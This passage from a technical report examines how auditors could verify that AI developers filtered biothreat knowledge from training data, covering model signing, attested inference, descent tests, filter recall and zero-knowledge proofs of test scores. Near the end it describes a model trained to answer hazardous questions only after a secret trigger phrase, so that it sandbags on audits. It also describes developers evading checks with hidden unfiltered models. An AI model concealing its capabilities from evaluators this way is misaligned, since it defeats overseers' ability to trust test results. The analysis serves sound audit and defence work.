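Some AI developers now sign their models the way software publishers sign programs. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that uses a signed list of the hashes of every file in a model. The list can cover weights, settings, the tokenizer and datasets.

Long-lived signing keys must be guarded, because anyone who steals one can sign anything with it. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids them. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links a new key to that identity. The publisher signs the model's hash with the key, sends the signature to Sigstore's public transparency log and never uses the key again. The log returns a Merkle proof that it contains the entry.

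According to *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, the log lets users confirm that they received the same version as everyone else, and lets publishers who watch it spot signatures they did not authorise. Without a log, a hash may be worthless. *Caleta* (2026), which presents a tool for checking locally run models, points out that a hash comparison is only as secure as the source of the expected hash. An attacker who controls the download page could replace both the model and the hash beside it.

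*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, distinguishes claims about a model's hash, about how the model was produced, and about its properties, such as a test score. All three depend on the signer's identity. If a developer signs the sentence "we filtered our data at a threshold of 0.0105", the signature proves who made the claim, but the claim could still be false. CoSAI proposes that users then trust that signer less in future. This could deter a developer with a reputation to lose, because a signed and logged claim is hard to deny or quietly edit.

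CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could change the weights before publication. It also recommends signing again after each fine-tuning, distillation or quantization. Google (2025) says its guarantee about signed models holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

A developer can give more detail about training by attaching an in-toto statement, which is a signed claim, in a standard format, about how software was made. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes statements that list the datasets, code, software versions and settings behind a model and tie them to the model's hash. An automatic gate would then admit, quarantine or block the model. For a filtering claim, the gate could require the Merkle root of the audited corpus. The proposal has no measurements yet, and it does not settle how to check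 that the developer used only the listed datasets.

Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, but *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* cites studies which found that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection, used that site's older signing option. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking a signature when a server downloads a model is still a manual step. As of June 2025, the signing format did not yet include details of training data, according to Maruseac and colleagues.

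### Open weights and models behind an interface

With open weights, a user can easily check the end of the chain by hashing the download and comparing the result with the last record. On a server with 128 virtual processor cores, the software behind *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* hashed the 30 gigabytes of files for Llama 3.1 8B in about a second. The 2.3 terabytes of files for Llama 3.1 405B took 32 minutes. Signing added about half a second, and checking a signature took about 6 milliseconds.

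Many people download a quantized copy that someone else made, and its hash will not match the original's. If the quantization program always produces the same output from the same input, a verifier can repeat the conversion and compare hashes, which takes far less computing than repeating any training. Otherwise, the conversion needs its own attested record.

A user who reaches the model through a website or a programming interface never receives the weights, so cannot check them directly. One solution is attested inference, in which the provider runs the model in a TEE. The user's software sends a new random number as the challenge. The TEE returns a quote covering that number, the serving program, the hash of the loaded weights and a public key. The user then encrypts the question with that key. Reviewers still have to confirm that the serving program refuses unrecorded add-ons and does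 not forward questions to another model.

Attested inference adds little overhead. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that confidential mode on an Nvidia H100 reduced the number of tokens processed per second by 4 to 8%, and by less for larger batches and longer inputs. That makes each token about 4 to 9% more expensive. On Intel processors without a GPU, the reduction was below 10%, but it was 12 to 24% when the model was spread over two processors. The attacks on TEEs described earlier also apply to attested inference.

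A proof of inference doesn't require trusting the chipmaker, but it takes much more computing. Anthropic's FlashProve prototype used roughly 72 times the usual amount. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, say cryptographic methods in general take hundreds of seconds per token, though their figure includes methods that also hide the question from the server. At 200 seconds per token, a 500-token reply would take about 28 hours.

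Sampling could reduce the computing needed for proofs. The provider would sign every reply together with a commitment to the weights, and an auditor would then demand proofs for a random one in 1,000 replies. If each proof took 72 times as much computing as the reply itself, this would add about 7% to the total. If the provider had used another model for 1% of a million replies, the audit would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing it. But if the provider had switched models only for a single question from an important customer, the audit would miss it 99.9% of the time.

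Commercial services currently offer much less. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that two of four vendors sign the calls their models make to outside tools. Those signatures let the provider detect tampering but don't let an outsider verify which model made the call.

### Testing descent when hashes no longer match

When a record is missing, statistical tests can still show whether one model descends from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of the two models. Each layer has thousands of hidden units in an arbitrary order, since shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's output. Fine-tuning alters the units but keeps their order.

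The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks how often the paired units have the same position. For unrelated models, every pairing is equally likely. With only ten units, all ten pairs would have matching positions by chance about once in 3.6 million comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained from its parent's weights on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as the parent was trained on.

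Someone could try to hide a model's origin by shuffling its units after fine-tuning. A second test is unaffected by shuffling. It uses two separate values that many models compute for each unit, matches one model's units to the other's once by each value, and checks whether the two matchings agree. This test also found every related pair of models, and its scores for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as chance predicts. It still worked after the researchers replaced any one of a model's 32 main blocks of hidden units with a retrained one. Unlike the first test, it has no proven false-positive rate.

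The auditor needs both sets of weights, which a provider may refuse to hand over. A test by Kuditipudi and colleagues requires only the tested model's probabilities and the order of the original training data. As described earlier, a model tends to predict documents from late in training better than early ones, so the test measures the correlation between how well the model predicts each document and when the original run used it. If the developer shuffled the data randomly, any correlation in an unrelated model would be due to chance, so the false-positive rate can be calculated exactly.

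The correlation is small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many documents. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a typical test would cost $179 at May 2025 prices for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. If the interface returns only text, the auditor can check whether the model continues a passage with the right token. With one try on each of three million passages, this test gave a p-value of 0.00016 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. A developer that wants to keep its corpus secret could reveal the order of only the Wikipedia pages.

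The same test revealed a false statement about training data. According to its documentation, one 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on a version of the corpus without duplicates, but its predictions matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$. Someone may have uploaded the wrong file, so the test is useful even when nobody suspects cheating.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested text from an unknown source. Looking for phrases from the training data required several hundred thousand tokens of text. Retraining copies of the model on the last part of its data in a new order reduced this to a few hundred tokens, but would be expensive for a frontier model.

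Other tests compare how two models reply to the same prompts. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports that one such method found 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. Using the same method, Kuditipudi and colleagues found that two Pythia models from separate runs on nearly the same data gave more similar replies than a Pythia model and one of its own fine-tuned versions. This is a serious weakness for an audit, because a developer's filtered and unfiltered models would also come from separate runs on nearly the same data.

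| Test | What the auditor needs | Reported accuracy | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | All 69 related pairs found | Counts a distilled model as unrelated |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Training order and many queries | p-value of at most 1 in 100 million for all but six of over 40 models | Can miss models that fine-tuning has badly degraded |
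| Comparison of replies | Replies from both models | 91% of related pairs found | Can confuse separate models trained on similar data |

Some newer methods need less access or give a different kind of answer. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text from the tested model, but assumes the provider does not recognise the test questions and change the replies. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a list of possible parents and limits the chance that a true one is left out. A developer could also plant a fingerprint, a distinctive response to certain questions, in the verified model. The fingerprint in *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) still appeared for 87 to 99% of test queries after fine-tuning. But a dishonest developer could plant the same fingerprint in an unfiltered model.

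A positive result from any of these tests shows that two models are related, but a fine-tuned descendant of the verified model may have learned hazardous biology since the two diverged. A developer could also secretly train a second model from the same starting weights, on the same documents in the same order, with the removed papers added. Both the weight test and the training-order test would probably link this model to the verified run, because they detect the random choices that the two runs share. Comparing the two models' hashes would immediately reveal the difference.

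### Models with no record

Anyone can download open weights and fine-tune them on the papers that the filter removed. The original chain remains valid for the original file, and the new model simply has no record of its own. A company could refuse to run models without records, but someone who wants a model for making weapons would not care. (How well filtered models resist such fine-tuning is a separate question.)

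The chain also can't reveal a second model that the developer trained elsewhere. With attested inference, users can verify only which weights produced the answers they received, so the developer could run an unfiltered model on a private server for its staff or selected customers, and every check on the public model would pass. Detecting the second model would require accounting for the developer's other computing.

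## Does proof that a filter ran show that the filter works?

A valid proof can show that a filter ran even if the filter is nearly useless, such as a word list whose only entry is "phlebovirus". Even if the first four links all held, the model would still learn about every other virus. The fifth link, that the filter removes what it should, needs evidence about hazardous text and what models learn from it.

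### Recall and precision

A filter's recall is the share of hazardous documents that it removes. Its precision is the share of removed documents that really are hazardous.

Take a corpus of a billion documents, 100,000 of them hazardous. A filter with 95% recall removes 95,000 of these and leaves 5,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents, about ten million of those go too, and its precision is

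$$\frac{95{,}000}{95{,}000 + 9{,}999{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

The 5,000 hazardous documents the filter missed outnumber the 4,400 that the cheating developer put back in earlier examples. An honest developer with a mediocre filter can therefore leave as much hazardous text in the training data as a cheating one, though the cheating developer could choose to put back the most dangerous documents.

Low precision may be tolerable, since ten million documents are only 1% of this corpus. In a blog post on their study, O'Brien and colleagues write that removing about a tenth of the training data did little harm on most benchmarks, which led them to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. But filtering can make models worse at related subjects. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed the fifth of a corpus most related to medicine and found that the resulting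 models did worse on biology questions, while their predictions of general text hardly changed.

A filter can catch nearly all hazardous documents and still flag mostly harmless ones. The word list in Deep Ignorance caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set, and 44 to 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, depending on which documents O'Brien and colleagues included. But more than a third of the test documents were hazardous. The list flagged 8.42% of the main corpus, and if only one in 10,000 documents there were hazardous, about 0.1% of the flagged documents would be.

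The 98% figure is also weak evidence about the open web, because the test set's web documents came from those the word list had already flagged and so could not include any it missed. In effect, the figure measures recall on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. Adding the classifier as a second stage cannot raise recall, because the classifier only reviews documents that the word list flags.

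### What filtering has achieved

O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, then tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, so the team dropped 405 that three other models could all answer from the choices alone, leaving 868. They also ran a "cloze" version, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer without showing it the choices together. Random guessing scores 25% on either version.

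| Filter in main phase, then in annealing | Multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list, then word list ("strong") | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list, then both stages ("weak") | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

The weak filter removed half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice questions and 84% of it on the cloze questions. The differences between filters are too small to rank them, because a score of 35% on 868 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

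Filtering also made the knowledge harder to put back. The researchers fine-tuned the models on biothreat papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. They point out that this is not much computing for a determined attacker. Good data may be scarcer than computing power, since building the WMDP papers and questions cost over $200,000.

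Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt is much easier. One test used 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of hazardous papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models did little better than guessing. With the right abstract in the prompt, they scored close to the unfiltered model. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore use hazardous information it found online.

In Anthropic's study, Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Guessing would score 25%, so accuracy above that level fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% relative reduction that the post reports. Given the two margins, the reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41%. The researchers found no significant loss on their tests of harmless abilities.

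Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. When whole documents were filtered out, the largest model needed about 30 times as much computing as an unfiltered model to predict medical text equally well. Removing individual medical tokens instead raised this to more than 7,000 times. Both effects grew with model size. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in very capable models, which might learn from the few samples that slip through, and they call for tests beyond 7 billion parameters.

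Filtering also seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can produce toxic text, for example, without any specialist knowledge.

### How hard is it to teach the knowledge back?

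Glarou and Jaggi's result looks much worse for filtering. Their filtered 1-billion-parameter model learned to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model after training on only 100,000 tokens of them. That is about 16 papers of the length used in the Deep Ignorance attack, which used 300 million tokens and still fell short.

Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predict the text of medical papers, which partly depends on style and stock phrases that a model can probably pick up quickly. Deep Ignorance used WMDP-Bio, which tests factual knowledge. The studies also compared their filtered models with different kinds of unfiltered model. Glarou and Jaggi's had trained on educational web pages, so matching it on medical papers was a modest goal, while the one in Deep Ignorance had trained on academic papers during annealing.

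Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) also measured text prediction in *Beyond Data Filtering* but found far more resistance. They removed biology articles from Wikipedia and trained a 254-million-parameter model on the rest. The model needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with one that had trained on those articles, whereas Glarou and Jaggi's model of similar size needed 120,000. A claim that a filtered model "resists fine-tuning" therefore means little unless it specifies the comparison model, what was measured and the attack used.

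### How much leftover text undoes the effect?

The clearest evidence on missed documents comes from a small experiment by Shilov and colleagues, who trained a 64-million-parameter model on simple stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish by filtering out the Spanish stories. The model's Spanish improved quickly when the filter missed even a few of them. Rathi and Radford saw a similar pattern when they randomly flipped their classifier's labels. A small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further errors did less additional damage. Setting a stricter threshold partly made up for a poor classifier but also removed more harmless text.

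Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models need more accurate filters, citing Souly and colleagues' finding that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor whatever the size of the corpus. If a fixed number of documents could also teach a model hazardous knowledge, recall would have to rise as corpora grew. A filter with 95% recall would leave 50,000 hazardous documents in a corpus ten times as large as the one in the example, and holding the number at 5,000 would take 99.5% recall. But a backdoor is one simple rule, so the finding may not apply to hazardous knowledge, and Rathi and Radford measured the opposite trend, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters.

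A model's learning from hazardous text may also jump once the amount that gets past the filter crosses a threshold. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes abrupt changes in how much a model learns from a source as the source's share of the data or the model's size changes. If hazardous text behaves like this, a filter that is good enough for one model could be useless for a larger one. Nobody seems to have measured how many missed documents would make a biosecurity filter ineffective for a frontier model, so a verifier cannot yet estimate risk from a filter's recall.

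Shilov and colleagues propose an alternative that tolerates missed documents. The developer keeps flagged text in the training data but lets it change only a small reserved set of weights, then sets those weights to zero after training. In a test where Spanish stories stood in for hazardous text, unflagged stories mostly changed the reserved weights too. With a fifth of the Spanish text unflagged, about 144 million tokens, the model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from one million. This method would change what a developer has to prove, though, because the hazardous text is in the training data on purpose. The developer also ends up with a version of the model from before the weights were zeroed, which still has the hazardous knowledge.

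### Attesting to a filter's recall

A developer could use the methods described earlier for secret filters to prove how many documents from a hidden labelled sample its committed filter caught. If the filter catches 950 of 1,000 hazardous documents, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 93.5% to 96.3%. That range would leave between 3,700 and 6,500 hazardous documents in the example corpus.

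That interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the sample resembles the hazardous text in the real corpus, which is harder to ensure. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they asked a language model to write some. On these, a large model following written instructions scored highest on a combined measure of precision and recall, at 0.96, ahead of a smaller fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. But when the team used the two together to filter real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained without any filter. The fine-tuned classifier worked well alone. They suspect that the synthetic documents were too unlike real ones. A verifier relying on an accurate attestation of the 0.96 score would therefore have chosen the wrong filter.

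The remedy is to draw the sample from the raw corpus and have experts label it, including documents that the filter kept. The random audits described earlier cannot find hazardous documents that the filter missed, because they rerun the declared filter, which would pass the same 5,000 documents again. Only about one in 200,000 documents in the filtered corpus is hazardous, so a verifier would need to check about 600,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding one, which would take experts 10,000 hours at a minute per document. A stronger classifier could pick out the most suspicious documents for the experts, but it would also miss some hazardous ones.

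### Attested tests of the model

A verifier can also test the finished model for hazardous knowledge. A TEE can run the test without revealing the questions to the developer or the weights to the verifier. The verifier encrypts the questions so that only a reviewed test program can read them. That program checks the weights against the last training record and signs the score. PAL\*M, the attestation system from Chantasantitam and colleagues, already produces signed test scores of this kind.

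Testing takes far fewer machines than training, so a neutral operator could host it, which would reduce the risk of a developer tampering with its own hardware. Besides testing the model with questions, the program could give it a search tool, or fine-tune a temporary copy on hazardous papers and test that copy again. The fine-tuning attack in Deep Ignorance took about 17 hours on two GPUs.

### zkLLMPoT

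The zero-knowledge counterpart is zkLLMPoT, in which Liang and colleagues prove a committed model's score on text an auditor chooses.

1. The auditor chooses a scoring rule and a range of acceptable scores. The developer turns the model's architecture and the rule into a fixed set of equations.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test text and send it over, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit it.
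4. The developer runs the model on the text and commits to the score and to the output of every layer.
5. The developer proves the calculation backwards from the score. At each layer, a claim about the layer's output becomes one claim about its input and another about its weights.
6. The auditor checks that these claims join up, that they match the commitments and the test text, and that the score falls in the range.

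If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $S$ for the test text, $f_\theta$ for the model's predictions and $\mathcal{L}$ for the scoring rule, the proof establishes that the score $v$ satisfies

$$v = \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(S)\big)$$

The score is usually the model's loss on the text. The auditor could instead use the probability of correct answers to test questions, or compare two groups of texts. Changing the scoring rule changes only the last part of the equations.

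The computation needed for the proof does not grow with the length of training, because the proof covers one run of the finished model. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token passage, Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 131 seconds on one Nvidia A100 and that the auditor can check the result in less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes about half an hour and is done once per model. If each of the 868 questions in the Deep Ignorance test needed its own proof, the whole test would take about 32 hours.

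The team calculated these times by timing each type of operation separately, on made-up data with the right dimensions, and adding the results. They did not prove a real model's score from start to finish. Like most such proofs, this one uses a whole-number copy of the model. The proof also covers only fixed passages, so it would not suit a test in which the model works through a long task with tools.

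The name stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, but the proof does not cover how the model was trained. The developer could have trained on every document that the filter was supposed to remove, and the proof would still be valid if the model scored within the range.

### Why not test the model and ignore the data?

Some people would see that as an advantage. A regulator ultimately cares about what a model can help someone do, and a single score from a direct test would reflect the effects of a poor filter, undeclared data and later fine-tuning. The verifier would not need to see the corpus. Filtering is also less direct. As Rathi and Radford note, filters remove text *about* a subject, which is only roughly the text that builds the dangerous ability. A model might even develop a dangerous ability by combining information from harmless documents. *Open Technical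 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether this happens in practice as an open question. If it does, a model could be dangerous even if the proof about its data were flawless.

A test measures only the knowledge that testers manage to draw out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with one trained on unfiltered data and then put through circuit breaking, a later round of training that scrambles a model's processing of hazardous topics. In ordinary tests, both kinds of model showed about equally little hazardous knowledge, though circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple choice and filtering slightly better on cloze questions. But a little fine-tuning on biothreat papers brought the circuit-broken model back to the unfiltered level. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also undid much of the protection, even though the articles taught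 it no hazardous biology, because the model had kept knowledge that the ordinary tests missed.

A model can appear to have lost more knowledge than it has. Glarou and Jaggi applied a similar suppression method, RMU, to their 1-billion-parameter filtered model. Its loss on the correct answers to medical questions was then 4.69 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.27 after filtering alone. Yet training on 150,000 tokens of medical papers was enough to restore the model's ability to predict such papers, hardly more than the 100,000 needed after filtering alone.

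A dishonest developer could also train the model to answer hazardous questions only after a secret phrase, a backdoor much like those Souly and colleagues planted. The auditor's questions would not contain the phrase, so the model would appear not to know the answers. Committing to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions would not prevent this, because the developer only has to know the subject of the test.

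Honestly run tests are also noisy. On 868 four-choice questions, a model that guesses every answer will usually score between 22% and 28%, which is within 3 points of the 25% expected by chance. The entire drop that Chen and colleagues measured was 2.9 points, about as large as that margin.

Retesting the model after fine-tuning answers part of this objection, because it would expose knowledge that circuit breaking had only hidden. But the result depends on how well the verifier attacks the model, as the wide spread in recovery figures shows, and the verifier needs hazardous text for the attack.

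### Using both kinds of evidence

Evidence about the training data makes a low test score easier to interpret. If the verifier knows that the removed papers never reached the model, it becomes more likely that the model lacks hazardous knowledge than that the knowledge is hidden, and a secret phrase would unlock less of it. This evidence matters most for models with open weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can try fine-tuning attacks that the auditor never thought of.

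Tests can reveal failures that a proof about the data would not show. If the filter ran as declared but the model still answers most of the hazardous questions, the verifier can conclude that the filter failed without knowing whether the cause was the filter's poor recall, paraphrased papers or inference by the model.

Neither kind of evidence shows how much the filter contributed. A low score might mean only that the model would be weak at biology even without filtering. O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. could measure the effect only because they trained matching models on filtered and unfiltered data. A developer won't train a frontier model twice for an audit, but it could train a small pair of models on samples of the two committed corpora, with attestation for both runs. One run in Deep Ignorance took about 15,600 GPU-hours, so at $2 per GPU-hour a pair of that size would cost a little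 over $60,000. The verifier would still have to judge whether the result applies to the full-size model. The small pair would understate the filter's effect if the trend that Rathi and Radford found continues, but would overstate it if very large models can learn from the few documents the filter misses.
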